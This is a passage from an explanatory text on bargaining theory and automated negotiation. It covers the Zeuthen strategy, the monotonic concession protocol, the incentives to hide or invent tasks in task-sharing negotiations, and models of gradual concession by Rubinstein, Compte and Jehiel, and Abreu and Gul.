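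The third combination is harder to rule out, because it makes Ann's chance of refusing depend on Bob's figure and not on hers. That chance does not fall when her loss grows, so monotonicity as Endriss states it does not strictly exclude this case. Endriss writes that the postulates fix the function "almost" uniquely. The case of equal figures, in which both concede, needs a further version of the fourth postulate that allows for simultaneous concessions.

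Endriss raises a different objection in a footnote to the conference paper. Harsanyi assumes that Ann gets Bob's offer as soon as she accepts it. But Bob may accept hers at the same moment, and the outcome should then be random. If so, accepting is worth

*p*<sub>B</sub> · *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) + (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) · ½(*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*))

This makes accepting more attractive, since she might win the toss. The highest chance of refusal she can tolerate falls from (*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*)) / *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) to (*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*)) / (*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*)). In the example, Ann's limit drops from 0.6 to about 0.43 and Bob's from 0.75 to 0.6. The new limit equals *Z* / (2 − *Z*), which rises whenever *Z* rises, so the same party always has the lower limit. As Endriss notes, the more complicated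 assumption leads to the same rule.

### What the parties need to know

To follow the strategy, Ann must know how much Bob values both offers and how bad a breakdown would be for him. She does not need to compare her satisfaction with his, because each ratio uses only one person's utilities, and doubling all of Bob's utilities leaves his ratio unchanged. But the ratios are meaningful only if both parties measure from the same conflict deal, and a party's loss from conflict is easy to misjudge.

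Suppose a hotel has offered Ann a contract worth 3 to her and Bob has not heard about it. He still calculates her figure as 0.6 and his as 0.75, so he waits for her to move. She now has only 7 to lose from a breakdown, so her figure is 6/7, or about 0.86, and she waits for him. Neither concedes in round 2, so the talks end. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets nothing, although G would have given them 8 and 5. If Bob had known about the hotel, he would have moved to G, Ann would have followed, and they would have reached the same deal as in the original example. Dias and Vetschera credit a 1980 article by Vincent Crawford with the general point that the process can fail when the parties see the disagreement outcome differently.

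Dias and Vetschera cite a 1979 observation by Wagner that a party doesn't need to know the other's full utility function, only enough local information to work out the next concession. Even that much is hard to know about a stranger. Harsanyi took up the problem a year after his derivation, in *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function* (1957).

### Does the reasoning fit more than one round?

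Harsanyi's calculation has Ann weigh 10 against 4, as if she could only hold out for F or surrender to H. But she then offers G and ends up with 8. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, argued that the solution applies only to a single round unless bargainers "almost perversely ignore" the changes in each other's offers and continue to consider only total capitulation. In his own Zeuthen-type model, the wage falls within a range whose limits are the wage rates that maximise each side's expected gain from not conceding.

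Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, find two oddities in the standard model. Each party fears that the other will walk out but never considers walking out itself. Each also expects the other either to accept or to walk out, though the theory predicts that the other will usually make a counter-offer. They instead let each party expect a settlement somewhere between the two current offers. A confident party expects a settlement close to its own offer, and a fully confident party behaves exactly as in Zeuthen's model.

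If Ann and Bob both expect to meet halfway in round 1, Ann expects 7 and Bob expects 5. Their risk figures become 3/7 and 3/5, and Ann still concedes first. Dias and Vetschera prove that the process leads to the same Nash solution whenever both parties are equally confident, whatever their level of confidence. Otherwise, only the ratio of their confidence matters, and with concave utilities the process leads to a Nash solution weighted toward the more confident party. With contracts F, G and H, the outcome stays at G unless Ann is more than six times as confident as Bob, which gives F, or Bob is about 1.7 times as confident as Ann, which gives H. *Confidence in bargaining processes and outcomes* (2023) tested the extended model experimentally and found bargaining largely compatible with it, though agreements were more balanced than it predicts.

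This reply defends the Nash outcome against Saraydar's criticism, but each party must still compare its own figure with the other's. Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, drop that requirement. They assume that a stalemate does not end the talks at once, but that the risk of a breakdown grows the longer it lasts, for instance because a regulator may step in or a rival may buy the land both sides want. With F and H on the table and full confidence on both sides, Ann concedes by offering G when the risk reaches 0.6, whereas Bob would have held out until 0.75. The risk falls and then rises again, and Bob concedes when it reaches 0.375. The party with the lower figure moves first, although neither knows the other's utilities.

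The argument assumes that nobody bluffs and that both sides judge the danger similarly. A side that overestimates the danger concedes too early. The argument also requires a stalemate that can last, but the monotonic concession protocol ends the negotiation after one round without a concession. A program negotiating under the protocol therefore still has to know both figures.

Zeuthen and Hicks both had wage bargaining in mind, where a strike lasts some number of weeks and the resulting contract some number of years. Bishop thought that time was missing from the analysis, so he proposed a composite of the two theories that accounts for both durations instead of assigning conflict a value of 0.

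### Schelling's attack on symmetry

The economist Thomas Schelling criticized Harsanyi's first postulate. Without it, Ann could insist on F while Bob, expecting her to insist, accepts his 2, and this would also be an equilibrium of the single round.

Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, imagines a negotiation that ends when a bell rings at midnight, in which both players have exactly the same powers to speak, refuse and revise. At the last moment when offers can still be changed, each player must choose without seeing what the other does. The negotiation therefore reduces to one simultaneous choice. Both players know this from the beginning, so earlier talks may achieve nothing.

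Schelling argues that earlier talk can matter a great deal in real bargaining because the players use it differently. Suppose two players have to divide 100 objects of equal value and must agree on exactly who gets which. If only one has listed the items he wants, his list is the only proposal on which they can coordinate at the last moment, and the other may have to accept it even if it is lopsided. A theorist who assumes that both players always behave alike rules out this tactic in advance, because whenever one player tried to drown out the other, the other would be doing the same. Schelling also argues that the expectations rational players would have of each other cannot justify the assumption of symmetry.

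A paper that Harsanyi later included in his collection *Papers in Game Theory* defends the postulates against these objections. Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, concludes that of the two approaches, later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's. Schelling's objection has less force for the designer of a protocol than for an economist describing wage talks, because the designer can give every program the same powers and may even recommend the same strategy to all of them. But a company that writes its own program can ignore the recommendation.

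### Do bargainers concede when the rule predicts?

Vetschera (2018), in *Zeuthen–Hicks Bargaining in Electronic Negotiations*, tested the rule on 231 computer-based negotiations between students playing a singer's agent and a music company. They could choose among 240 possible contracts and did not have to take turns or make concessions. The party with the lower risk figure made about 56 percent of the 1,316 changes of offer, whereas predicting that the two sides would alternate would have been right almost 90 percent of the time. Fandel (1985) studied wage bargaining in the German metal industry and found that the side the rule predicted moved in over 70 percent of steps. Vetschera suggests that professionals may come closer to the model than students do.

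The students did not know each other's utilities, so they could not have applied the rule exactly. Vetschera also tried assuming that each student believed the other's interests were the exact opposite of their own. On that assumption, in 85 percent of steps both students would have thought it was their own turn to concede, and the rule predicts nothing for those steps.

Negotiations with more steps that followed Zeuthen's rule in both timing and size ended closer to the Nash solution. But for the individual, a smaller step, taken by the party whose turn it was to concede and large enough to raise the product but not to reverse the comparison, was associated with about twice as much extra utility as a full Zeuthen step. These are correlations, and students in strong positions may have been able to concede less.

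## Can a party gain by departing from the Zeuthen strategy or by lying?

If one deal has a larger Nash product than all the others, nobody gains by departing from the Zeuthen strategy against an opponent who follows it. Suppose every deal is Pareto-optimal, *x* is the deal with the largest product, and Bob follows the strategy. Whatever Ann does, Bob never concedes past *x*, so any agreement gives him at least as much as *x* would, and therefore gives Ann no more than *x* would. She can get *x* by following the strategy herself. With contracts F, G and H, for example, Ann might repeat F in round 2 in the hope that Bob will concede. His risk figure is higher than hers, so he also stands still, and both get nothing.

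The argument fails when two deals tie for the largest product, as deals 2 and 3 do in the original negotiation.

### The last step

When Ann offers deal 2 and Bob offers deal 3, each would lose 25 out of 75 by accepting the other's offer. Both have a risk of one third, so the strategy requires both to concede and leave the outcome to a coin toss.

But if Ann knows that Bob is about to concede, she can repeat deal 2 and get 75 for certain, and Bob can reason the same way. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

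| | Bob concedes | Bob stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Ann concedes | 62.5, 62.5 | 50, 75 |
| Ann stands still | 75, 50 | 0, 0 |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out this flaw in 1989. Game theorists call this situation a game of chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In two of its equilibria, one party insists and the other gives way. These are of little use to designers who want to recommend the same strategy for every program. Such designers need a strategy that is a best reply to itself, and in this game that strategy must involve chance.

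Let *q* be the probability that Bob stands still. If Ann concedes, she expects 62.5 · (1 − *q*) + 50 · *q*. If she stands still, she expects 75 · (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.2. The game is symmetric, so if both parties stand still with probability 0.2, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. Both concede 64 percent of the time, exactly one concedes 32 percent of the time, and the talks collapse 4 percent of the time. Each party expects 75 · 0.8, or 60.

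The extended Zeuthen strategy adds this gamble to the ordinary strategy for the last step. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that it is an equilibrium, so a company can announce that its program uses it without making the program exploitable. It is less efficient, however. Two programs that both followed the ordinary strategy would expect 62.5 each, and with the extended strategy each expects 2.5 less, because the negotiation sometimes ends in a conflict that both could have avoided. Endriss notes that when the parties do reach a deal, it still has the largest Nash product.

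The loss depends on how far apart the last two offers are. Let *h* be what a party gets from its own offer and *l* what it gets from the other's. If the parties' positions are symmetric, each stands still with probability (*h* − *l*) / (*h* + *l*) and expects to get 2*hl* / (*h* + *l*). If the lawyers struck out deals 2 and 3, leaving only deals 1 and 4, each party would stand still with probability 0.6, the talks would collapse 36 percent of the time, and each party would expect to get 40.

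Zlotkin and Rosenschein introduce the problem with an even more extreme example. Two postmen each have one letter for the same address. If one carries both letters, he saves nothing and the other saves the whole trip. Here *l* is 0, so under the formula both are certain to stand still, and both end up walking to the address. A postman would gain by conceding only if the other conceded too, and in that case he would do better to stand still.

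The equilibrium also does not protect Ann from a stubborn opponent. If Bob's program always stands still at the last step while Ann's keeps to the 0.2, her expected payoff drops from 60 to 40. Bob still expects 60, so he has no reason either to be stubborn or to avoid it.

### Putting the coin toss on the table

Ann or Bob can gain by departing from the ordinary strategy because the negotiation can end in a coin toss that neither is allowed to propose. If a toss between deals 2 and 3 were on the list of deals, it would have the largest product. There would then be no tie, and departing from the strategy would gain a party nothing.

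Zlotkin and Rosenschein do this for the postmen. In their "mixed deal", the postmen agree on a division of the letters and a probability *p*. They carry out that division with probability *p*, and otherwise each takes the other's share. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that if the postmen may propose mixed deals, the Zeuthen strategy is an equilibrium without any extension and leads to a deal that gives both the same expected saving. Both postmen must be willing to gamble and to carry out whatever the draw decides.

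### The one-step protocol

Endriss describes a much simpler protocol in his lectures. Both parties simultaneously propose one deal each, and the proposal with the higher Nash product wins. If the products are equal, a coin toss decides. The obvious strategy for a party is to propose its favourite among the deals with the largest product.

Ann therefore proposes deal 2, Bob proposes deal 3, and each expects 62.5. If Ann proposed deal 1 instead, its product of 2,500 would be smaller than Bob's 3,750, and she would get 50. She would also get 50 if she proposed deal 3. With any list of deals, a proposal with a smaller product than Bob's leaves Ann with his deal, and no proposal can have a larger product. The strategy is therefore stable and the outcome always efficient. The protocol also needs only one round, and it remains stable and efficient in ties where the monotonic concession protocol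 cannot be both.

Endriss then asks why anyone should accept such a protocol. In Zeuthen's model, two people who each weigh the danger of a breakdown reach the agreement with the largest product of utilities, although neither aims for it. The one-step protocol makes this product part of its rules, so the parties must agree beforehand that it is the right way to settle their dispute. The protocol also leaves out nearly everything that happens in bargaining, since nobody concedes, takes a risk or responds to an offer.

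It also requires somebody who knows both utility functions to calculate the products. If the referee of a one-step negotiation relies on the parties' reports, Ann can claim that deal 3 is worth 40 to her when it is worth 50. The product for deal 3 then falls to 3,000, so deal 2 wins outright and she gets 75.

### Hiding a letter

In the postmen's problem, anybody who knows the map and each postman's letters can work out what every deal is worth to both, although preferences are generally hard to check. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore suppose that both parties declare their letters before the negotiation. A party that lies about its letters changes which deals seem possible and what they seem to be worth, so even a perfectly stable protocol then works from false values.

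Endriss gives an example in which two postal workers, Emma and Finn, each have letters for the same two houses. One house is 1 kilometre from the post office and the other is 2 kilometres away in a different direction. Alone, each would walk 6 kilometres. If they split the work, the one who goes to the near house walks 2 kilometres and saves 4, and the one who goes to the far house walks 4 and saves 2. The product of their savings is 8 either way, so a coin toss decides who goes where, and each expects to save 3 kilometres.

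Now suppose that Finn hides his letter for the near house. He seems to have only a 4-kilometre walk, so sending him to the far house would seem to save him nothing, and the product of that deal is 0. If he goes to the near house with Emma's letter, he seems to save 2 and Emma also saves 2. The product is 4, which makes this the only deal with the largest product. Finn delivers Emma's letter and his own hidden one to the near house and really saves 4. His expected saving has risen from 3 to 4, and Emma's has fallen from 3 to 2.

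Finn's lie is safe because nobody asks to see a letter he has not mentioned. He gains even more from it if the two use the monotonic concession protocol with the extended Zeuthen strategy. Without the lie, there is a tie at the last step, so each would expect to save only about 2.67. Hiding the letter also removes this tie.

### Inventing a letter

Finn can get the same result by claiming too much work. Suppose he declares both of his real letters and invents one for a third house, 3 kilometres beyond the near one. Delivering all three would take him 12 kilometres. Emma would not go to the third house, because the trip there and back is 8 kilometres and she can deliver all her own letters in 6. Finn must therefore go there, and he can deliver to the near house on the way. Emma goes to the far house and saves 2 kilometres. Finn seems to save 4 of his 12 kilometres, but he actually turns round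 at the near house and saves 4 of his real 6.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such an invented task a phantom. Finn could not produce the letter if Emma asked for it, but she has no reason to ask, because under this deal she never has to carry it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume throughout that each party can check whether the other has kept its promises, but only for tasks that really exist, and that a lie can be discovered only during the negotiation.

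Both lies work because the letters can be divided in only a few ways. Finn can eliminate the division he dislikes by changing the apparent numbers a little. Lotteries with adjustable odds remove this advantage.

### Betting the whole bag

In an "all-or-nothing" deal, a weighted draw decides which worker delivers every letter while the other stays at the post office. The odds are set so that both expect to save the same amount. If Emma and Finn are honest, the whole round is 6 kilometres, the draw is even, and each expects to save 3 kilometres.

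If Finn hides the letter for the near house, his walk appears to be only 4 kilometres, so he has a one-third chance of drawing the whole round. But when Emma draws it, he still has to sneak out to the near house, a walk of 2 kilometres. He walks 3.33 kilometres on average and saves about 2.67, less than he would have saved by telling the truth.

Inventing the letter is worse for him. The apparent round grows to 12 kilometres, and since he claims to have brought most of the work, he has to do all of it with probability three quarters. His real expected saving is 1.5. In the other quarter of cases, Emma draws the round, asks for the letter to the third house, and finds that it does not exist. If the penalty for proven liars were large enough, nobody would take the risk.

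If doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, some all-or-nothing deal always has the largest Nash product. Such a deal involves no unnecessary walking, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that dividing the letters may get them delivered sooner. They add that the results would change if both workers had to wait at the post office until the last letter had been delivered.

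### Which lies pay

Finn can also declare a letter that does not exist and quickly write one if Emma has to carry it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a decoy. A penalty for missing letters does not deter this lie, because Finn can produce the letter.

In 1996 Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out when each kind of lie can benefit the liar in negotiations between two parties over how to divide tasks. The answer depends on how the costs of tasks combine, and they distinguish three classes of problem, each contained in the one before.

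- In a *subadditive* problem, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. Delivering letters on any map is subadditive as long as the postmen must return to the post office.
- In a *concave* problem, an extra task also never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. Delivering letters is concave if the map has no loops, and so is sharing the results of database queries.
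- In a *modular* problem, the cost of two sets together is exactly the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Sending faxes is modular, since each connection has its own price. So is delivering letters when every house has its own road from the post office.

In the table, "can pay" means that at least one problem in the class gives a party a reason to lie, and "never" means that none does. A plain division has no lottery, and "any lottery" covers both all-or-nothing deals and draws between two ways of sharing the work.

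| Class | Deals on offer | Hidden task | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Plain division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never | Never, given a penalty | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Any lottery | Can pay | Never, given a penalty | Can pay |
| Concave | Plain division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never | Never | Never |
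| Concave | Any lottery | Can pay | Never | Never |
| Modular | Plain division | Can pay | Never | Never |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never | Never | Never |
| Modular | Any lottery | Can pay | Never | Never |

The results apply to any protocol whose equilibrium strategy leads to the deal with the largest Nash product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein include the monotonic concession protocol among these, but that is not quite right with plain divisions, because the extended strategy sometimes ends in conflict when there is a tie.

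### Why decoys can pay

Emma and Finn now have a different map. A 7-kilometre ring road passes the post office and six houses, all spaced one kilometre apart. A 2-kilometre path runs from the post office to the third house, with a seventh house halfway along it. Emma has letters for the first two houses, which she could deliver in 4 kilometres. Finn has letters for the other four on the ring, which he could deliver in 6 by going round the long side and returning by the path. Delivering all the letters takes one full round of 7 kilometres. If both are honest, they draw lots for the full round so that Finn gets it with probability 9/14, and each expects to save 1.5 kilometres.

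Finn then declares a decoy letter for the house on the path. He would pass the house anyway, so his own walk still seems to be 6 kilometres, but the full round now seems to be 9. His chance of drawing the full round falls to 11/18. If he draws it, he skips the decoy and walks 7 kilometres, so his expected saving rises by 0.22 to about 1.72 kilometres. If Emma draws it, she delivers the worthless decoy too and walks all 9 kilometres, so her expected saving falls by 1 to 0.5 kilometres.

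The odds explain the gain. The probability that Finn has to do everything is

½ + (*c*<sub>F</sub> − *c*<sub>E</sub>) / 2*C*

where *c*<sub>F</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub> are the two workers' declared costs of working alone and *C* is the declared cost of the full round. If Finn has more work than Emma, raising *C* without raising *c*<sub>F</sub> brings his odds closer to even. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that such a decoy, which costs the liar nothing extra when working alone, may help and can never hurt. Finn needs to know only that his own work costs more than Emma's. He doesn't need to know where her letters are going.

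This trick is impossible in a concave problem, because a decoy adds at least as much to Finn's own declared cost as it adds to the cost of the full round. The apparent joint saving, *c*<sub>F</sub> + *c*<sub>E</sub> − *C*, therefore cannot fall. Emma gets half of it, and her half is a real saving because she would deliver the decoy if she had to, so the lie leaves her no worse off. Since the lie cannot increase what the two really save together, Finn cannot be better off.

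### Why hiding can still pay

In the 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no safe lie benefits the liar if the parties always settle on an all-or-nothing deal, and conjectured that the same holds for lotteries in general. They considered only hidden and phantom letters. *The case of the lying postman* then refuted the conjecture by showing that hiding a letter can benefit the liar when the parties may agree on other lotteries. It also showed that decoys never benefit the liar on maps without loops.

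A party can gain by hiding letters, for example on a star-shaped map where six 1-kilometre roads lead from the centre to houses A to F. Finn has letters for every house except B, and Emma for every house except F. Each would walk 10 kilometres alone, and visiting all six houses takes 12. If both are honest, each expects to save 4 kilometres.

If Finn hides his letter for A, one of the deals that appear best is a draw in which one worker takes A and F and the other takes the remaining four houses. Finn gets A and F with probability three quarters, and he then delivers his hidden letter along with Emma's letter for A, with no extra travel. Otherwise he has to make an extra trip to A. His expected saving is 4.5.

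An all-or-nothing draw has the same apparent product but would save him only about 3.83. If the protocol picked one of the two deals at random, he would still average about 4.17, more than the 4 he gets by being honest. A designer who wants honest declarations in a concave problem should therefore allow only all-or-nothing deals, even though other lotteries are just as efficient.

These guarantees don't carry over to problems in which one party's actions can help or hinder the other. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two cars approaching a junction. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other wants to go, but not how much getting there is worth to them. If the drivers declare these values before negotiating, they may misstate them. The paper compares a "strict" and a "tolerant" mechanism for handling the declarations,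 and finds that the strict one is more stable but less efficient.

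## Why would rational parties concede step by step at all?

Two Zeuthen players who know each other's utilities can work out their final deal before the first round, yet they exchange a series of offers that each knows the other will refuse. In the best-known economic model of bargaining, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the players don't do this. Ann and Bob, for example, have 100 euros to divide under the alternating-offers protocol, with no deadline. An agreement one round later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is below 1.

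Let *x* be what a party can get when it is its turn to propose. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* to him now. Ann therefore offers him exactly δ*x* and keeps the rest, so

*x* = 100 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 100 / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, Ann asks for 52.63 euros, Bob accepts the remaining 47.37, and the talks end. He might threaten to refuse anything below 60, but she has no reason to believe him, since refusing would get him at most 52.63 a round later, which is worth 47.37 to him now. This immediate agreement is the only equilibrium without empty threats. A more patient party gets more. If delay costs Ann 5 percent a round and Bob 10 percent, she gets about 69 euros when she goes first.

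Real bargaining usually takes longer. One obvious reason is that people don't know each other's reservation values. A buyer who would gain little from a deal loses little by waiting, so his refusals are evidence that he cannot pay much more. Economists have built many models of this kind, but *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) points out that they tend to have several equilibria, so theorists need further arguments to choose among them. Other models keep the parties' preferences public and change some other part of Rubinstein's set-up.

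### Concessions that improve the other side's fallback

In Rubinstein's model, a refused offer has no effect on what happens later. *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995) considers parties who take turns giving up part of the amount still in dispute. They cannot reclaim what they have given up, and they receive nothing until the talks end. On its turn, a party may instead call an arbitrator, who splits what remains equally at a cost of *c* to each party.

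If arbitration is so expensive that nobody would use it, the talks take two steps. Ann concedes about half of the 100 euros, and Bob concedes the rest. He gives in because her offer would now give him about 50 euros while his would give her nothing, so delay hurts him more.

Now suppose the arbitrator costs each party only 5 euros. If Ann concedes 50, Bob can call the arbitrator, who awards him half of the remaining 50. He ends up with 50 + 25 − 5 = 70 euros and Ann with 25 − 5 = 20. She would have got 45 by calling the arbitrator herself at the start. The table gives the same calculation for other opening concessions, ignoring the cost of delay.

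| Ann's first concession | Bob can secure by calling the arbitrator | Most that Ann can still get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 | 30 |

Every euro Ann concedes raises Bob's fallback by half a euro. If she concedes more than 20, she can no longer get the 45 she could have had at once, whatever Bob does next. In general, if she concedes *C*, Bob can secure 50 + *C*/2 − *c*, and she will not concede unless she expects at least 50 − *c*. The two amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so *C* is at most 4*c*. The last concession can be at most 2*c*, because a party facing a larger one would rather pay the arbitrator and keep half of it. With *c* at 5 euros, Ann and Bob need at least six concessions to settle by themselves.

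If delay costs 4 percent a round, six concessions would waste about 18 euros, while arbitration wastes 10, so both parties would call the arbitrator immediately. A cheaper arbitrator can make matters worse, because as long as the parties still settle by themselves, a lower *c* means smaller steps and longer talks. A further cut helps them only when *c* is low enough for them to go straight to arbitration. Compte and Jehiel also find positions in which each side prefers to wait for the other to move first, and others in which both choose arbitration although a possible settlement would have been better for both.

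*Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) extends the result beyond arbitration. Concessions are gradual whenever a party's concession improves the other's fallback and using the fallback wastes something compared with a negotiated deal. A divorcing couple who may end up in court are in this position if the judge considers what each has already offered. Withdrawing an offer would not help much if the judge remembered it, so the model explains cautious steps even where parties may withdraw offers. It does not explain small steps in the monotonic concession protocol, because there the conflict deal is worth the same to Bob whatever Ann has offered him.

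### Refused offers that remain available

A union leader who has publicly turned down a 3 percent raise will find it hard to accept 2 percent. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assume that a party that refuses an offer can never later accept a worse one. They find that sufficiently patient parties delay agreement until the deadline.

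A two-round negotiation is enough to show why. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 euros, a coin toss decides who proposes in each round, both get nothing if the last offer fails, and δ is 0.9. Ann wins the first toss. If refused offers lapse, Bob can refuse and wait for the second toss, which gives him all 100 euros if he wins and nothing if he loses. Refusing is therefore worth 0.9 · 50 = 45 euros to him, so Ann offers him 45, keeps 55, and they settle at once.

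Now suppose that once Bob has refused an offer *x*, he can never get less than *x*. If he refuses and Ann wins the second toss, she must give him *x*, so refusing is worth 0.9 · (50 + *x*/2) to him. He accepts only if *x* is about 82 or more, which would leave Ann with 18. She does better to offer nothing and wait for the last round, which is worth 45 to her. Bob also expects 45, as he would without the commitment, so the commitment costs Ann 10 euros and gains him nothing. If δ were below about 0.76, Ann would lose so much by waiting that she would make Bob an acceptable offer in the first round.

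*Bargaining and contribution games with deadlines* (Yu, 2018) uses a two-sided version of the commitment, in which the proposer will not make an offer worse than an earlier one and the other party will not accept one. The proposer's commitment is the rule against retreat, and in the two-round example that rule alone causes the delay. If Ann may not lower her offer, Bob can refuse it and still accept it later, so a generous early offer gives him a reason to wait.

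This is an argument against adding a ban on retreat to ordinary alternating offers with a deadline. The monotonic concession protocol limits the damage with its standstill rule, under which Bob risks the conflict deal if he refuses Ann's offer and waits for the deadline without conceding. A designer who bans retreat but allows standstills may get a long standstill followed by a last-minute settlement.

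### Cooperation that nobody can undo

Some concessions take effect as soon as a party makes them. When two countries disarm over several years, for example, each becomes safer as the other destroys its weapons. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model this as a game in which each of two players chooses a level of cooperation in every round and may raise it but never lower it.

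In their numerical example, a player at level *a* whose partner is at level *b* gets *b* − *a*²/2 in that round, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. The best joint outcome is for both to be at level 1, which gives each of them ½ in every round, a discounted total of 2.5.

If the players could lower their levels, they could go to level 1 immediately. A player who cheated by staying at 0 would get 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner would drop to 0. That total is less than the 2.5 from cooperating, so nobody would cheat. If the players can't lower their levels, the partner is stuck at level 1 and the cheat gets 1 in every round, a total of 5, so neither player can risk going straight to level 1.

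The only punishment left is to stop raising one's level, so the players must always expect further increases. In the best equilibrium in which both move together, their levels go from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.556 and 0.593, and approach 0.8 without reaching it. Each gets a total of 2 instead of 2.5. They cannot get close to level 1 because the next joint step there is worth almost nothing to either player, while skipping one's own part of it still brings a noticeable gain. Lockwood and Thomas prove that this holds for all smooth payoff functions, however patient the players are, although the loss shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1.

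In this model, the ban on retreat stops a player from cutting cooperation, but it also stops the partner from punishing a cheat that way. The second effect is stronger in the example at every discount factor δ. If levels were reversible, the players could go at once to level 2δ, or to level 1 if δ is at least ½. With irreversible levels, they start at δ/2 and never exceed δ.

The result applies to concessions that benefit the other side immediately. When Ann moves from deal 1 to deal 2, Bob receives no flour or money until they sign, so he can't collect the benefit of her concession while refusing to move himself. Lockwood and Thomas also point out that steps can be gradual without being irreversible. Governments have cut tariffs gradually even though they could raise them again, and economists explain this by arguing that each cut changes the economy in ways that make the next one easier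 to sustain.

### Opponents who may be stubborn

Abreu and Gul assume that each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it demands a fixed share forever and refuses anything less. A rational party can pretend to be stubborn. Suppose Ann and Bob each demand 60 of the 100 euros, each has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, and the money loses 10 percent of its value a week.

If Ann lowered her demand to 55, Bob would know that she is rational, because a stubborn person would never do that, but she would still be unsure about him. Abreu and Gul prove that if the parties can make offers in quick succession, a party in her position accepts 40 almost immediately. She may as well accept 40 in the first place, so the only sensible choices are to hold out or to give in completely.

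The result is a war of attrition, in which each party waits for the other to give up. Each week of waiting costs Ann 10 percent of the 40 euros she could have now, or 4 euros, and she gains 20 euros if Bob gives in. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in if he gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a week. In equilibrium both parties give in at this rate, at random times, for about 15 weeks. Anybody still holding out after that is certainly stubborn. A rational party expects 40 euros, no more than it could have had by giving in on the first day.

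Small differences in reputation have large effects. If Bob's chance of being stubborn is 10 percent and Ann's remains 5 percent, Ann concedes immediately with probability one half. As both chances shrink towards zero, so does the delay before agreement.

The model explains long standoffs followed by a sudden surrender. Abreu and Gul also show that, after the opening demands, the outcome does not depend on the details of the protocol if both parties can make offers frequently. A ban on retreat would change little in such talks, since nobody has a partial concession to take back. The result does not cover the monotonic concession protocol because one round without a concession ends the talks. This rule turns the war of attrition into the game of chicken from the last step of the Zeuthen strategy.

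Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found in *Bargaining and reputation* that laboratory subjects do imitate stubborn types. But Compte and Jehiel (2002) show in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that if both parties have an alternative better than accepting the other's inflexible demand, each reveals itself as rational as soon as possible. If another customer would give Ann 45 euros, she will never accept 40 from Bob, so he gains nothing by holding out for 60.

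Partial concessions reappear when backing down carries a penalty that depends on the demands. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a party that moderates its demand leaves the other more room to back down, which makes it harder for the other to stand firm. Bargainers who know each other well still agree at once in this model, but in the equilibria with delay, demands change gradually.

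### A rule against repeating an offer

A protocol can also forbid repeated offers. In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) analyse a protocol by the economist Nejat Anbarci in which the parties take turns proposing deals in any order, but neither may propose a deal that either has already proposed. If they refuse every deal but one, they accept the last, since both prefer any deal to none. With *m* deals, the talks take at most *m* rounds. The parties need only rank the deals, without attaching numbers to them.

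Ann ranks the original four deals 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, and Bob ranks them in the opposite order. The equilibrium strategy is to propose the remaining deal that the other side likes least, unless some deal ranks low for both, which is then proposed first. A party accepts an offer if it is at least as good for them as the deal that would otherwise be left at the end. Ann proposes deal 1 and Bob refuses. Bob proposes deal 4 and Ann refuses. Ann proposes deal 2 and Bob refuses, which leaves only deal 3. If Bob had started, they would have ended on deal 2.

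Ann moves from deal 1 to deal 2 and Bob from deal 4 to deal 3, which looks just like monotonic concession, but the steps are unnecessary. Ann could open with deal 3 and Bob would accept it, because under the ban on repetition, refusing would remove deal 3 from the list and leave him with deal 2. Under a ban on retreat, he could refuse deal 3 and still get it later. If waiting made Ann even slightly worse off, she would propose deal 3 at once.

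The equilibrium can also involve a retreat. Suppose there is also a bad contract worth 30 to each of them, which both rank next to last. Ann now opens with this contract, and Bob refuses it. On her next turn she proposes deal 1, which is worth only 25 to him, a move the monotonic concession protocol would forbid. Opening with the bad contract uses up a turn, so the talks now end on deal 2 and Ann gets 75 instead of 50.

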